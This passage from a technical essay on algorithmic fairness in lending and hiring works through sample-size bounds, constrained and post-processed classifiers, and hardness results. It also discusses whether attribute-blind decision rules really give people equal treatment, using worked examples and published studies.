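The noise in each of these rates depends on the number of people in one cell, a combination of group and label. If a cell makes up a share *P* of the population, a sample of *n* people contains about *nP* of its members, and the noise in its rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nP*). The smallest cell therefore limits how accurately the lender can measure the gap, however large the other cells are. Demographic parity does not depend on labels, so the size of the smaller group sets the limit. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) accordingly measures the sample size for an audit by the minimum number of people needed from each group.

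A lender could nominally avoid this problem by measuring gaps as shares of the whole population instead of rates within cells. But if a group's repayers made up only 0.5% of all applicants, the lender could refuse all of them and the measured gap would be at most half a percentage point. Woodworth and colleagues reject such a definition for this reason.

### A sample size for one fixed rule

Suppose a lender draws its records from a large population with the same proportions as the 200 applicants: 32.5% are repayers in group a, 17.5% are defaulters in group a, 28% are repayers in group b and 22% are defaulters in group b. The lender has already fixed one rule and wants to estimate both the true positive rate gap and the false positive rate gap between the groups to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

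The false positive rates need more data, because both groups have fewer defaulters than repayers. The variance of a sample rate is largest when the true rate is 50%, so the variance of the gap between the two false positive rates is at most

$$\frac{0.25}{0.175\,n}+\frac{0.25}{0.22\,n}\approx\frac{2.56}{n}.$$

To be 95% confident that both gaps are within 5 points, the lender can require 97.5% confidence for each, which corresponds to about 2.24 standard errors under the normal approximation. Setting 2.24 × √(2.56/*n*) equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 5,200. About 900 of these records are defaulters in group a.

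Woodworth and colleagues prove a more cautious bound, which does not rely on a normal approximation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the larger of the two gaps in the sample differs from the larger of the two in the population by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(16/\delta)}{n\,P_{\min}}},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the share of the smallest cell. With a 5-point tolerance and δ = 0.05, this requires about 53,000 records, ten times as many. If the smallest cell made up 1% of the population instead of 17.5%, the bound would require about 920,000 records. In both cases about 9,200 of them must come from the smallest cell, so a lender short of data gains most by seeking out records from that cell.

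### Choosing among many rules

This calculation assumes that the lender fixed the rule before looking at the data. A learner instead compares many rules and keeps the most accurate one whose gap in the sample meets the cap. Suppose 1,000 rules break the cap in the population, but each has a 1% chance of meeting it in the sample. About ten will pass the check. If breaking the cap makes them more accurate than the fair rules, the learner will choose one of the ten.

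*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) compared the disparity of neural networks on training data and on new data, using the COMPAS criminal records with gender as the protected attribute. The two differed noticeably under every fairness method tested, particularly when training data were scarce, and the size of the difference varied with the method.

Repeated checks make the problem worse, as when a lender measures the gap after each round of training and stops once it seems small enough. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, treat all such choices as part of the learning process. They show that limiting what the final model reveals about the protected attribute does not by itself make a measured parity gap carry over to new people. Their guarantee also requires a limit on how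 much the model depends on the particular features and group entries in the archive. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) bounds the population gap for demographic parity and equalized odds, both for a classifier drawn at random from a learned distribution and for the majority vote of that distribution.

According to *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), no learner with finite data can guarantee similar performance across groups on every distribution, even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. This worst-case result concerns performance rather than approval rates. A lender can always equalize approval rates by approving everyone, so for the criteria used here the difficulty is keeping the gap between groups small without losing too much accuracy.

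### When correcting a finished predictor fails

A lender might avoid constrained training by first learning the most accurate predictor it can and then correcting it, as Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed. The correction sets an approval probability for each combination of the predictor's output and the person's group, and uses no other information.

Woodworth and colleagues give an example in which correcting a trained rule to satisfy equalized odds works badly. The inputs are the group and one other feature. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people repay. Group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, with 475 of the repayers in group 1 and 475 of the defaulters in group 0. The other feature matches the outcome for 90% of people, whatever their group. The most accurate rule approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, with an error rate of 5%. Because its output is identical to the group,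 the correction can only set one approval probability per group. Equalized odds requires those two probabilities to be equal, so the corrected rule has an error rate of 50%. A rule that used only the other feature would satisfy equalized odds exactly, with an error rate of 10%.

An attribute-blind learner would find that better rule at once, since it cannot use the group. But it would fail in the same way if a permitted feature were a near-perfect copy of the group.

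The correction fails here because a yes-or-no decision discards most of the information in the data about each person. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that correction works when it starts from the exact probability of repayment. Woodworth and colleagues reply that this probability generally can't be learned exactly from a finite sample, and that limiting the family of predictors makes the correction fail again. For example, if a linear predictor may use only one of the two inputs, it will use the group, and the correction will again return a constant.

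### Constrained training and its two-step repair

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the learner must take fairness into account during training. The direct way is to pick the rule with the fewest errors on the sample among those whose sample gap is below a chosen limit. They show that with enough data this rule is nearly as accurate as the best non-discriminatory rule in the family. But their bound on the rule's population gap grows with the family's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity. The VC dimension is the largest number of people to whom the family can assign every possible pattern of approvals and refusals. For linear rules with 20 features and a free cut-off, it is 21.

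Their Theorem 2 shows that the dependence on complexity is real. For some family of rules and some population, constrained training returns, with probability at least one half, a rule whose gap is at least

$$\frac{3\log\big((|\mathcal H|-1)/5\big)}{4\,n\,P_{\min}},$$

where |𝓗| is the number of rules in the family. With a million rules and 100 people in the smallest cell, this is about 9 points. With 1,000 people in the cell it falls below one point. This lower bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* in their upper bound, so the two together do not settle how large the penalty is for big samples.

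The learner can split the data in half, run constrained training on one half, and use the other to correct the resulting rule. The correction sets only four approval probabilities, one for each combination of group and the trained rule's decision, so it has little room to fit noise. Suppose the trained rule approves 80% of repayers in group a and 76% in group b. Under equal opportunity, the correction could approve one in six of the people in group b whom the rule refused, which raises the rate there to 80%. Under equalized odds, it adjusts all four probabilities together.

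The correction is cheap because training has already made the gap small. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if a rule's gap is at most α, removing the gap entirely adds at most α to its error. The number of records that the whole procedure needs is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{P_{\min}}\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right),$$

where ε is the allowed excess error. Complexity affects only the accuracy term. The fairness term has the same order as the number of records needed just to detect a gap of α in a single fixed rule, so up to a constant factor no method could need fewer.

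An attribute-blind learner cannot use this procedure as it stands. The rule from constrained training uses only the permitted features, but the correction requires each new applicant's group. In the example, the correction gives a refused applicant a one-in-six chance of approval in group b and none in group a. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) adapts the procedure to data with only a deliberately scrambled version of the attribute, but its corrected predictor still takes that scrambled version as an input. A blind lender that stops after constrained training still has a fairness term of order VC/α². With 20 features, it could need about 21 times as many records to guarantee the same gap, ignoring constants.

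### Computational hardness

Constrained training also requires the learner to find the rule in a family that makes the fewest errors, which is impractical for almost any interesting family. Ordinary learning avoids this problem by replacing the error count with a convex loss. Standard software can minimize this loss efficiently for linear predictors.

Under equalized odds, a convex loss does not guarantee that learning is computationally efficient. Woodworth and colleagues study the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. Their benchmark is the lowest hinge loss among linear scores whose approve-or-refuse decisions satisfy equalized odds exactly. Their Theorem 3 states that coming within 1/8 of this benchmark, with equalized-odds gaps below 1/8, takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the learner may return any function. The theorem assumes that refuting random K-XOR formulas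 is hard. A K-XOR formula is a list of equations, each of which fixes whether the sum of K unknown bits is odd or even. Refuting here means distinguishing a random list from one in which some choice of bits satisfies almost every equation.

The proof turns an ordinary learning problem into a fair learning problem. It takes any population in which some linear rule has a low error rate and calls it group 1. It then adds a group 0 whose members have only two possible sets of features, with probabilities chosen so that a predictor with low loss and small gaps must also predict well in group 1. If the best linear rule errs on less than a tenth of the original population, a fair learner would produce a rule that errs on at most about 46% of it. Under the K-XOR assumption, finding even such a rule, which is only slightly better than guessing, takes exponential time in general.

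The result is consistent with Alabi and colleagues' theorem that, when there are few groups, group objectives can be learned efficiently whenever ordinary agnostic learning is efficient. Conversely, Woodworth and colleagues show that solving the fair problem would solve a hard case of agnostic learning. Together, the two results suggest that the difficulty comes from agnostic learning itself. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* that the same contrast appears without any fairness constraint. Finding a linear rule that fits every record is easy if one exists, but if none does, finding a linear rule with close to the fewest errors may be intractable.

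The hardness applies to worst-case populations, so the ordinary learners used in reductions methods may still work well on real data.

### A relaxation that is easy to compute

Woodworth and colleagues also propose a weaker criterion, equalized correlations, which constrains only covariances. For a score *R*, it requires

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R,A)\,\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Cov}(R,Y)\,\operatorname{Cov}(Y,A).$$

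If the groups repay at different rates, any score that predicts repayment will tend to correlate with group membership. The criterion allows this correlation, but only as much of it as the difference in repayment rates explains.

For a linear score, this is one linear equation in the weights, so a learner can minimize any convex loss under it with standard methods. An attribute-blind learner can fix the weight on the protected attribute at zero and keep the equation for the other weights. It then needs the attribute only to estimate covariances from the archive. Woodworth and colleagues also give a formula that turns the best unconstrained linear score under squared loss into the best fair one. A blind rule cannot use it because it includes the person's own value of *A*.

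When the features, attribute and label jointly follow a normal distribution, equalized correlations and equalized odds are equivalent for linear predictors. A binary attribute such as sex is not normally distributed, nor is a binary label such as whether someone repaid. Without joint normality, the equalized correlations criterion has the same weakness as the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues.

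### Tuning a single multiplier

Xiaotian Hou and Linjun Zhang's *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* gives a method that avoids the complexity penalty and that a blind learner can use. It starts from the formula for the best blind rule, which approves a person when 2η(*x*) − 1 > λφ(*x*). Here η is the probability of repayment, φ is the effect of an approval on the gap, and λ is the weight on each unit of gap.

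The lender first uses part of its archive to estimate η and φ with any learning method, then freezes these estimates. Starting from λ = 0, it raises the multiplier (or lowers it, if the gap is in the opposite direction) until the gap measured on fresh records falls to α − ε_α, where α is the cap and ε_α is a safety margin for sampling noise. The resulting rule is deterministic and takes only the permitted features. For a blind rule, errors in the estimate of φ can make the measured gap rise and fall as λ changes, so the lender may have to try a grid of values, although Hou and Zhang found that bisection search works well in practice.

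The complexity penalty disappears because the fresh records are used only to choose among rules that differ in λ. As λ rises, each person's decision changes at most once. People with a positive φ may go from approval to refusal, and people with a negative φ from refusal to approval. On 1,000 records, the candidate rules can produce only about 1,000 patterns of decisions, whereas linear rules with 20 features can produce more than 10⁴¹. With so few patterns, the measured gap is close to the true gap for every value of λ at once. The VC dimension of the candidate rules is at most 2, however complex the models for η and φ are.

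Their Theorem 1 therefore guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the true gap is at most α. Its only assumption about the data distribution is a condition that rules out ties at the boundary. It also requires α to be at least twice the safety margin plus a term for people whose estimated φ has the wrong sign. This term is zero for an aware rule, because the sign of φ depends only on the person's recorded group.

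The theorem's constants are too large for practical use. For equal opportunity with a 5-point cap and 95% confidence, its formula would require about 230 million repayers from each group. Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the tightest margin. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, whatever the distribution and however complex the underlying models.

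### What determines the loss of accuracy

The guarantee on fairness holds even if the estimates of η and φ are poor, as long as the cap is not too tight for them. The guarantee on accuracy is more demanding. Under further conditions on the population, Hou and Zhang bound the amount by which the learned rule's error exceeds that of the best fair rule:

$$\operatorname{err}(\hat f)-\operatorname{err}(f^*)\ \lesssim\ |\lambda|\,\varepsilon_\alpha\;+\;\varepsilon_\eta^{\,1+\kappa}\;+\;\big(|\lambda|\,\varepsilon_\varphi\big)^{1+\kappa}.$$

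The symbol ≲ means "at most a constant times", and λ is the multiplier of the best fair rule.

The term |λ|ε_α is the error added by the safety margin. The lender aims for a gap below its cap, and each unit of gap removed adds λ units of error. In the population of 200 applicants under demographic parity, λ is 0.4 for the best blind rule and 0.1 for the best aware one, so aiming for a 3-point gap instead of 10 would add 2.8 points of error to the blind rule and 0.7 to the aware rule.

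The term with ε_η reflects errors in the estimated probability of repayment. These errors change decisions only for people near the boundary, and κ measures how rare those people are. If κ is 1, an estimation error of 0.1 contributes about 0.01.

The last term reflects errors in φ, which the rule multiplies by λ. For a blind rule, φ includes the estimated probability of group membership.

When no constraint is needed, λ is zero and only the middle term remains. When the constraint binds and λ is at least 1, the excess error cannot shrink faster than 1/√*n*, even if very few people are near the boundary. In such populations, the excess error of ordinary classification can shrink faster.

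This method avoids the computational hardness because the lender estimates probabilities, which is computationally easy, instead of searching a family of rules for the best fair one. Hou and Zhang assume that these probabilities vary smoothly with the features. The accuracy guarantee is weak when the estimates are bad, so it is not agnostic in the sense of Alabi and colleagues.

### Why tight caps are harder for blind rules

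The multiplier appears in two of the three terms, and its possible size differs sharply between aware and blind rules. Under equal opportunity, an aware lender can always narrow the gap by refusing more people in the favoured group. Lowering that group's true positive rate by one percentage point means refusing 1% of its repayers, so the added error per unit of gap need never exceed those repayers' share of the population. In the population of 200 applicants, this keeps the aware multiplier below 0.325.

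A blind lender has no such option, and its multiplier λ can be as large as about 1/α. It can't be larger, because each further unit of gap removed adds at least as much error as the one before. If the lender is adding λ to the error per unit of gap removed when the gap is α, closing the rest of the gap adds at least λα, and the total error cannot exceed 1. With a cap of 5 points, this bound means the multiplier could be as high as 20. Hou and Zhang show that multipliers of this order occur for some populations at every α. They arise when the features carry little information about the group. Then φ is close to zero for everyone, and only a very large λ can move the threshold enough to narrow the gap.

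A large multiplier magnifies every mistake in φ. Hou and Zhang prove that this is unavoidable for any blind method that reliably meets the cap. If α is below roughly

$$N^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

there are populations on which every such method has an excess error that does not shrink towards zero. Here *N* is the total number of records, *d* is the number of features, and β measures how smoothly group membership varies with the features. With β = 1 and constants ignored, a million records give a limit of about 14 points for five features and 32 points for ten. These are worst cases, and a lender whose features predict group membership well can do much better.

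A tighter cap can make blind rules harder to learn, even though fewer rules satisfy it. The best fair rule becomes less accurate, and the learner also falls further short of that rule's accuracy.

### Experiments with the calibrated method

Hou and Zhang tested the method under equal opportunity, first on simulated data with five features. They used 1,000 records to estimate probabilities, 1,000 to tune the multiplier and 5,000 to test the result, and repeated the process 100 times. They compared it with the methods of Chen and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues, giving every method the same estimated probabilities. The results for blind rules at the tightest and loosest caps were as follows.

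| Method | Cap (points) | Average gap | 95th percentile of gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Zhang | 8 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 31.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | 8.2 | 15.7 | 27.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 8 | 9.7 | 20.2 | 27.2% |
| Hou and Zhang | 20 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 | 20.0 | 27.4 | 22.4% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 20 | 21.3 | 30.8 | 22.1% |

The older methods kept the gap near the cap only on average, so about half of their rules could exceed it. The calibrated method nearly always met the cap, but its error was about three points higher. Much of both the better compliance and the added error comes from the safety margin. At comparable gaps, the calibrated method's trade-off between error and gap was similar to that of Chen and colleagues' method.

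The method of Zeng and colleagues did worse partly because it measures the gap by averaging the estimated φ over approved people, so errors in φ distort the measurement. Hou and Zhang instead count approvals among people whose group the archive records. A lender should do the same when tuning a blind rule, since it still has the true attribute at that stage.

The simulations also show that tightening the cap raises error more for blind rules than for aware ones. When the cap went from 20 points to 8, the error of the best possible blind rule rose from 21.7% to 26.3%, while that of the best aware rule rose from 15.5% to 16.1%. The learned blind rule's excess error rose from 3.6 to 4.9 points, and the learned aware rule's from 1.5 to 2.2.

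On the US census income data, with gender as the protected attribute, all three methods had error rates of about 15% at almost every cap. The blind and aware versions were almost equally accurate, perhaps because features such as marital status carry information about gender. But the blind rule's 95th-percentile gap exceeded the cap at all four levels tested.

| Cap (points) | Average gap | 95th percentile of gap |
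|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 12.0 |

Hou and Zhang's experiments used a much smaller safety margin than the theorem's, and they prove no guarantee for it. In the simulation, the theorem's margin would have been more than 25, although a gap can never exceed 1. The margin they used there was about 7 points. Some of the excess may also be noise in the test measurements, since relatively few women in the census data have high incomes.

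### Sample sizes for low error in every group

Three papers from 2026 give tighter bounds on the number of samples needed for multi-group learning. The goal in these papers is a classifier whose error in each group is close to that of the best rule for that group. Such a classifier can still approve the groups at very different rates.

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that a learner needs about (*d*_G + *d*_H)/ε² records, where *d*_G and *d*_H are the VC dimensions of the collection of groups and the family of rules. A matching lower bound holds under mild conditions, even for learners with unlimited computing time. The paper's algorithm uses about this many records and makes polynomially many calls to an optimizer that searches for a group and a rule together. This joint search can be NP-hard even when searching for either one separately is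 easy.

Here ε limits a group's excess error multiplied by the group's share of the population. To guarantee an excess error of ε within every group that makes up at least 5% of the population, the general algorithm needs 400 times as many records. If each person belongs to only a few groups and the learner can list them, another of Okoroafor's algorithms reduces this factor to 20.

As a group's records accumulate, its excess error generally falls like 1/√(*nP*), where *P* is the group's share. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, identify a condition under which it falls like 1/(*nP*). A group meets the condition if, for example, none of its members has a probability of repayment close to one half and some rule in the family always predicts the likelier outcome. A single algorithm achieves the faster rate in groups that meet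 the condition and the slower rate in the others, without needing a list of which groups meet it.

Ardeshir and colleagues assume that every group has a rule in the family that makes no mistakes on it. The number of records needed then grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², even for infinitely many groups of limited complexity. The natural way to achieve this is to find one classifier that fits all the records and agrees with some rule in the family on each group, but this is NP-hard.

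A multi-group predictor may depend on which groups a new person belongs to, so a lender that cannot use protected attributes in prediction could use these methods only for groups defined by permitted features.

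## Does excluding the attribute give people equal treatment?

Keeping the protected attribute out of a rule usually costs a lender some accuracy and forces it to collect more data. The main reason to accept these costs is moral, and the argument has four premises:

1. People who differ only in a protected attribute should receive the same decision.
2. An attribute-blind rule guarantees this.
3. Decision-makers should also reduce gaps between groups that they cannot justify.
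4. They need the attribute in training to do so.

If all four premises are true, a decision-maker should train the classifier with the attribute and make decisions without it. The doubtful premise is that a blind rule guarantees equal treatment. A rule can leave out a person's recorded sex and still depend on other information in the file that correlates with it.

### The case for each premise

If a lender refuses a woman but approves a man with an identical record, the only explanation it can give her is her sex, which does not justify refusing anyone a loan.

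Privacy is another reason not to use the attribute in the decision. A lender can store past borrowers' attributes without their names and limit who sees them. But a rule that takes the attribute as an input requires it for every named applicant. Disclosing an attribute such as religion or sexual orientation may in itself put someone at risk.

People may also distrust officials who sort applicants by group, even for a good purpose. An official who can lower the cut-off for a minority can later raise it, and an applicant refused may never find out that it changed. Someone must also decide which group each applicant belongs to. In medicine, *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* argues that most racial and ethnic categories are too broad and do not account for people of mixed background.

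A blind rule guarantees equal treatment in a narrow sense, because changing the entry for sex never changes its output. The duty to reduce gaps between groups is strongest when the gaps come from past discrimination, and weaker when they reflect real differences in repayment. Lenders need the attribute during training because they cannot measure these gaps directly without it.

### People who differ only in sex are hard to find

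The guarantee covers two people whose recorded features are identical. If a lender's files include first names, it would cover hardly anyone, because few men share a first name with a woman. The lender could look up the usual sex for each name and apply different cut-offs to men and women. This rule would be formally blind but would make almost the same decisions as one that used each applicant's recorded sex. A blind rule can reproduce any aware rule when the features reveal the group exactly.

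More often, the features only partly predict group membership. The best blind rule then sets a lower threshold for people whose features are common in the disadvantaged group, whichever group they belong to. If women are the disadvantaged group, the rule helps men who resemble them, but women who resemble men lose out.

Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. The men average 11 years of work experience and the women 5, and the women tend to have longer hair. Past hiring depended only on experience. By the paper's formula, the chance of being hired was 5% with 9 years, 50% with 10.2 years and 99% with 12 years. The researchers trained a classifier on 70% of the applicants, using the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, and tested it on the rest.

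The constraint made hiring rates nearly equal, with the women's rate at 105% of the men's, but it did so by giving credit for long hair. The classifier rejected several women who had at least 12 years of experience and short hair. It hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that no sensible employer would use hair length. But any feature that carries information about the group, even one irrelevant to the job, can affect the best blind rule's decisions. This can also happen with training methods other than theirs.

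### The admissions study

Lipton and colleagues found the same effect in their master's admissions records after changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. Before that change, faculty had judged nearly equal shares of men and women above the bar for admission. The features included country of origin, areas of interest and test scores. A model trained on these features to predict gender would correctly identify which of a randomly chosen man and woman was the woman only 59% of the time.

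On the half of the data held out for testing, the constraint narrowed the gap in admission rates, but the constrained classifier also rejected 43 applicants whom the unconstrained one admitted. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of men. Many of the newly admitted applicants were men with features more typical of women. The changes mostly affected borderline applicants, and about 4,000 decisions stayed the same.

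However, the classifier trained without the constraint was not neutral either. Suppose two applicants each have a 60% chance of being above the bar. Women make up 20% of admitted people with the first applicant's features and 80% of those with the second's. Changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the training data lowers the first applicant's estimated chance to 57% and the second's to 48%. With a cut-off of 50%, the classifier admits the first and rejects the second. It therefore penalizes applicants whose features resemble women's, including men with those features, and the constraint partly reverses this penalty.

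The five women still have a strong complaint. The artificial rejections could only lower an applicant's estimated chance. If the estimates were otherwise accurate, everyone the unconstrained classifier admitted was more likely than not above the bar.

### Why blind rules change the order within a group

Divol and Gaucher (2024) prove in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. They begin with regression, which predicts a number such as a salary. In this setting, demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. A prediction function preserves order if, within each group, a person with a higher expected outcome always gets a higher prediction.

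Under their Proposition 1, no blind function can both satisfy parity and preserve order if the best unconstrained prediction violates parity and no one's features reveal their group with certainty. Every combination of features can then occur in both groups, so a function that ranks women correctly by expected outcome must rank everyone correctly. Such a function only stretches or compresses the original scale, and doing that in the same way for everyone cannot make two different distributions equal.

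Ties count as failures under the definition of order preservation, so a function that predicted the same salary for everyone would fail too. But the most accurate fair function can also reverse the order, as in this example with 100 men and 100 women.

| Features | Men | Women | Expected salary | Best fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common among men | 40 | 10 | 60,000 | 55,000 |
| More common among women | 10 | 40 | 50,000 | 55,000 |
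| Equally common | 50 | 50 | 56,000 | 56,000 |

Parity requires the same prediction in the first two rows, and 55,000 minimizes the squared error. People in the last row keep their original prediction because their features are equally common in both groups. As a result, the ten women in the first row now rank below the 50 women in the last row, although the ten women's expected salary is 4,000 higher.

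Divol and Gaucher also show that the best fair prediction for a person depends only on the outcome expected from their features and on how much more common those features are in one group than in the other. The prediction function therefore relies on an estimate of the protected attribute it does not receive.

For yes-or-no decisions, a fair rule can create envy within a group. Suppose an unconstrained rule would approve one woman and refuse another, but the fair rule does the opposite. The first woman then has reason to envy the second. Provided that features never reveal the group with certainty, the best blind rule under demographic parity avoids such envy only if it either only adds approvals or only adds refusals, compared with the unconstrained rule. In the admissions study, the constraint added both approvals and refusals.

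### Refused by a lenient lender and approved by a strict one

A lender's standard is the probability of repayment above which it would approve someone if it had no fairness constraint. Divol and Gaucher show that under demographic parity, a blind rule can refuse someone at a low standard and approve the same person at a higher one, even though raising the standard should only make approval harder. An example with 200 applicants shows how.

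| Type | Men | Women | Chance of repaying | Standard of 40% | Standard of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25 | 5 | 90% | Refuse | Approve |
| Q | 40 | 20 | 80% | Approve | Refuse |
| R | 5 | 25 | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| S | 30 | 50 | 10% | Refuse | Refuse |

At a standard of 40%, the lender wants to approve types P, Q and R, which include 70 men and 50 women. Refusing type P, a small group made up mostly of men, closes the gap with the least loss and leaves 45 men and 45 women. At a standard of 85%, the lender wants to approve only types P and R, which already include 30 men and 30 women, so no correction is needed.

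People of type P are among the safest borrowers, but only the stricter lender approves them. The lenient lender would find it hard to justify rejecting the five women of type P, especially since it approves 20 women of type Q who are less likely to repay. Divol and Gaucher prove that, under a mild technical condition, such reversals cannot happen if the features include the group or determine it exactly.

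### What fair neural networks learn about sex

*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) examines whether neural networks reconstruct a protected attribute in practice. The researchers used CelebA, a set of roughly 200,000 photographs with labels such as "male", "young" and "smiling". For each of 72 pairs of a label to predict and a label to protect, they trained networks with twelve different penalties on the gap in positive predictions. They then measured how accurately a simple linear classifier could recover the protected label from each network's last layer.

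In 71 of the 72 experiments, the protected label tended to be easier to recover when the penalty was heavier, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the networks predicted "attractive" with sex protected, accuracy in recovering sex rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

A network could contain this information without using it, so the researchers ran a second test. They approximated each fair network's decisions with a weighted sum of two scores, one for the label to be predicted and one for sex. The approximation disagreed with the network about as often as a retrained copy of the network did. They then replaced each person's sex score with the median score of the other sex. For the fairest networks predicting "attractive", this changed up to 30% of decisions, while retraining with a different random seed changed only about 7%.

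When the researchers trained networks on data relabelled by the method of Kamiran and Calders, the swap changed up to 35% of decisions. The swap changed few decisions when the networks predicted "smiling", where the penalty had only narrowed the gap from 15 to 10 points. In such cases, the researchers could not tell whether the network treated people differently by sex.

Lohaus and colleagues conclude only that some fairness methods treat people differently by sex or race on some datasets. Because retraining alone changes some decisions, they cannot be certain that any particular person lost out because of their sex. Photographs also make the protected attribute unusually easy to reconstruct. The admissions records contained far less information about gender, so a network trained on them could not have separated men from women nearly as well.

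Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, studied the opposite problem. They used image-editing software to change the apparent sex of people in photographs and checked whether classifiers' answers changed. On CelebA, one training method cut the share of changed answers from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the largest gap between the sexes in true or false positive rates, which equalized odds requires to be equal, rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. Jung and colleagues attribute such failures to features like hair length, which correlate with sex but stay the same when the software edits features such as beards and jawlines. A classifier can therefore give nearly the same answers whatever a person's sex and still leave a large gap between groups.

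### When reordering people is justified

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, work out when it makes sense to change the order within a group. In their example, education predicts income equally well for men and women, but bias lowers every woman's score by 10%. The ranking among women is still correct, so a lower cut-off for women restores the fair decisions without any reordering. More generally, they prove that separate cut-offs are enough if bias leaves the order within each group unchanged.

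Suppose past employers were biased specifically against mothers. The ranking among women is then wrong, and a lower cut-off for all women would still leave mothers ranked below equally qualified women without children. Reordering could correct this. But a blind rule under a parity constraint reorders people by how much they resemble the disadvantaged group, so it corrects the bias only if the bias was also stronger against people who resemble that group more.

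Goethals and colleagues also measured how much fairness methods change the ranking of people in five public datasets. On US census income data, one method trained a classifier against a second model that tried to guess the person's sex. It reversed the original model's order for about 11% of pairs of women and 9% of pairs of men. Another method, which builds new features with the attribute removed, ranked people within each sex in an order almost unrelated to the original. On the law school data, a third method nearly reversed the ranking.

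These figures show that a method can change the treatment of many individuals in ways that the usual measures of accuracy and group gaps do not detect. They do not isolate the effect of blindness, because the framework lets scores depend on the attribute, and retraining a network may reorder some people anyway. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) compares fair models with similar accuracy and fairness scores. On the COMPAS criminal records, the share of people whose decisions changed differed by up to 15% between methods.

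### Do ordinary predictors do the same thing?

Defenders of blind rules can reply that all prediction involves judging people by others who resemble them. An ordinary credit model refuses a reliable borrower with a poor credit history because other people with poor histories defaulted. On this view, a woman with short hair has no more reason to complain than that borrower does.

But a credit model uses credit history because it predicts repayment, whereas the constrained rule in the hiring simulation used hair length only because it predicted sex. Once experience was known, hair length did not help predict past hiring.

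This distinction is sometimes unclear, because an ordinary blind model also uses features as proxies when group membership helps to predict the label. The admissions classifier did this before anyone added a constraint. We should therefore compare two imperfect blind rules, since a constraint may remove one use of proxies while adding another.

A defender could also argue that intent and a rule's formal inputs matter in themselves. A lender with a higher cut-off for men has to classify each applicant by sex and act on that classification. A lender with a blind rule does neither, and can truthfully tell applicants that someone of the other sex with the same record would have got the same answer. This may matter a great deal to applicants who do not want an institution to label them.

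The argument is weaker when the rule uses features irrelevant to the decision. Telling a woman that she lost a job because her short hair made her statistically resemble a man is hardly more respectful than asking for her sex. Intent also matters to both sides of the argument, because the designer deliberately chose the rule to change how approvals are divided between the groups. Whether the law treats this as discrimination is a separate question.

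### Safeguards and their price

An employer could limit which features a rule may use, forbid changes that harm the disadvantaged group, or require that better qualifications never reduce an applicant's chances. These safeguards can have drawbacks, as an example with a small population shows.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women have long experience. Applicants with long experience succeed 55% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. Within each level of experience, 80% of the women and 20% of the men have long hair, which has no effect on success. Hiring everyone with long experience produces the fewest errors, but the hiring rate is 20 points higher for men than for women. The employer wants to reduce this gap to 10 points.

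| Rule | Changes in decisions | Men and women hired | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best blind rule | Rejects 12 men and 2 women | 48 and 38 | 1.4 |
| Best blind rule without hair length | Rejects 30 men and 20 women | 30 and 20 | 5.0 |
| Best blind rule that rejects nobody new | Hires 2 men and 12 women | 62 and 52 | 2.8 |
| Best aware rule | Rejects 10 men | 50 and 40 | 1.0 |

Removing hair length ends the discrimination by hair, but the employer then rejects ten times as many women as before, because it can only choose at random which people with long experience to reject. In real data, it is also hard to decide which features to remove because, as Goethals and colleagues point out, any feature may correlate with the protected attribute to some extent.

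A "do no harm" constraint protects members of the disadvantaged group whom the unconstrained rule would accept. Lipton and colleagues note that an aware rule can meet this constraint by never raising the cut-off for that group. A blind rule cannot use group membership, so when anyone's features could belong to a woman, it can protect every woman only by protecting everybody, as in the third row. That rule also prevents envy within groups because it only adds approvals. It adds twice as many errors as the unrestricted blind rule, but it is the only rule in the table that increases the number of women hired.

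The other three rules reduce the gap without hiring any additional women. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down", meaning that a method achieves equality by making the better-off group worse off. The best blind rule in this population makes both groups worse off. The best aware rule also levels down, so the problem is not specific to blind rules. An aware rule that only added approvals would hire ten more women and make two more errors.

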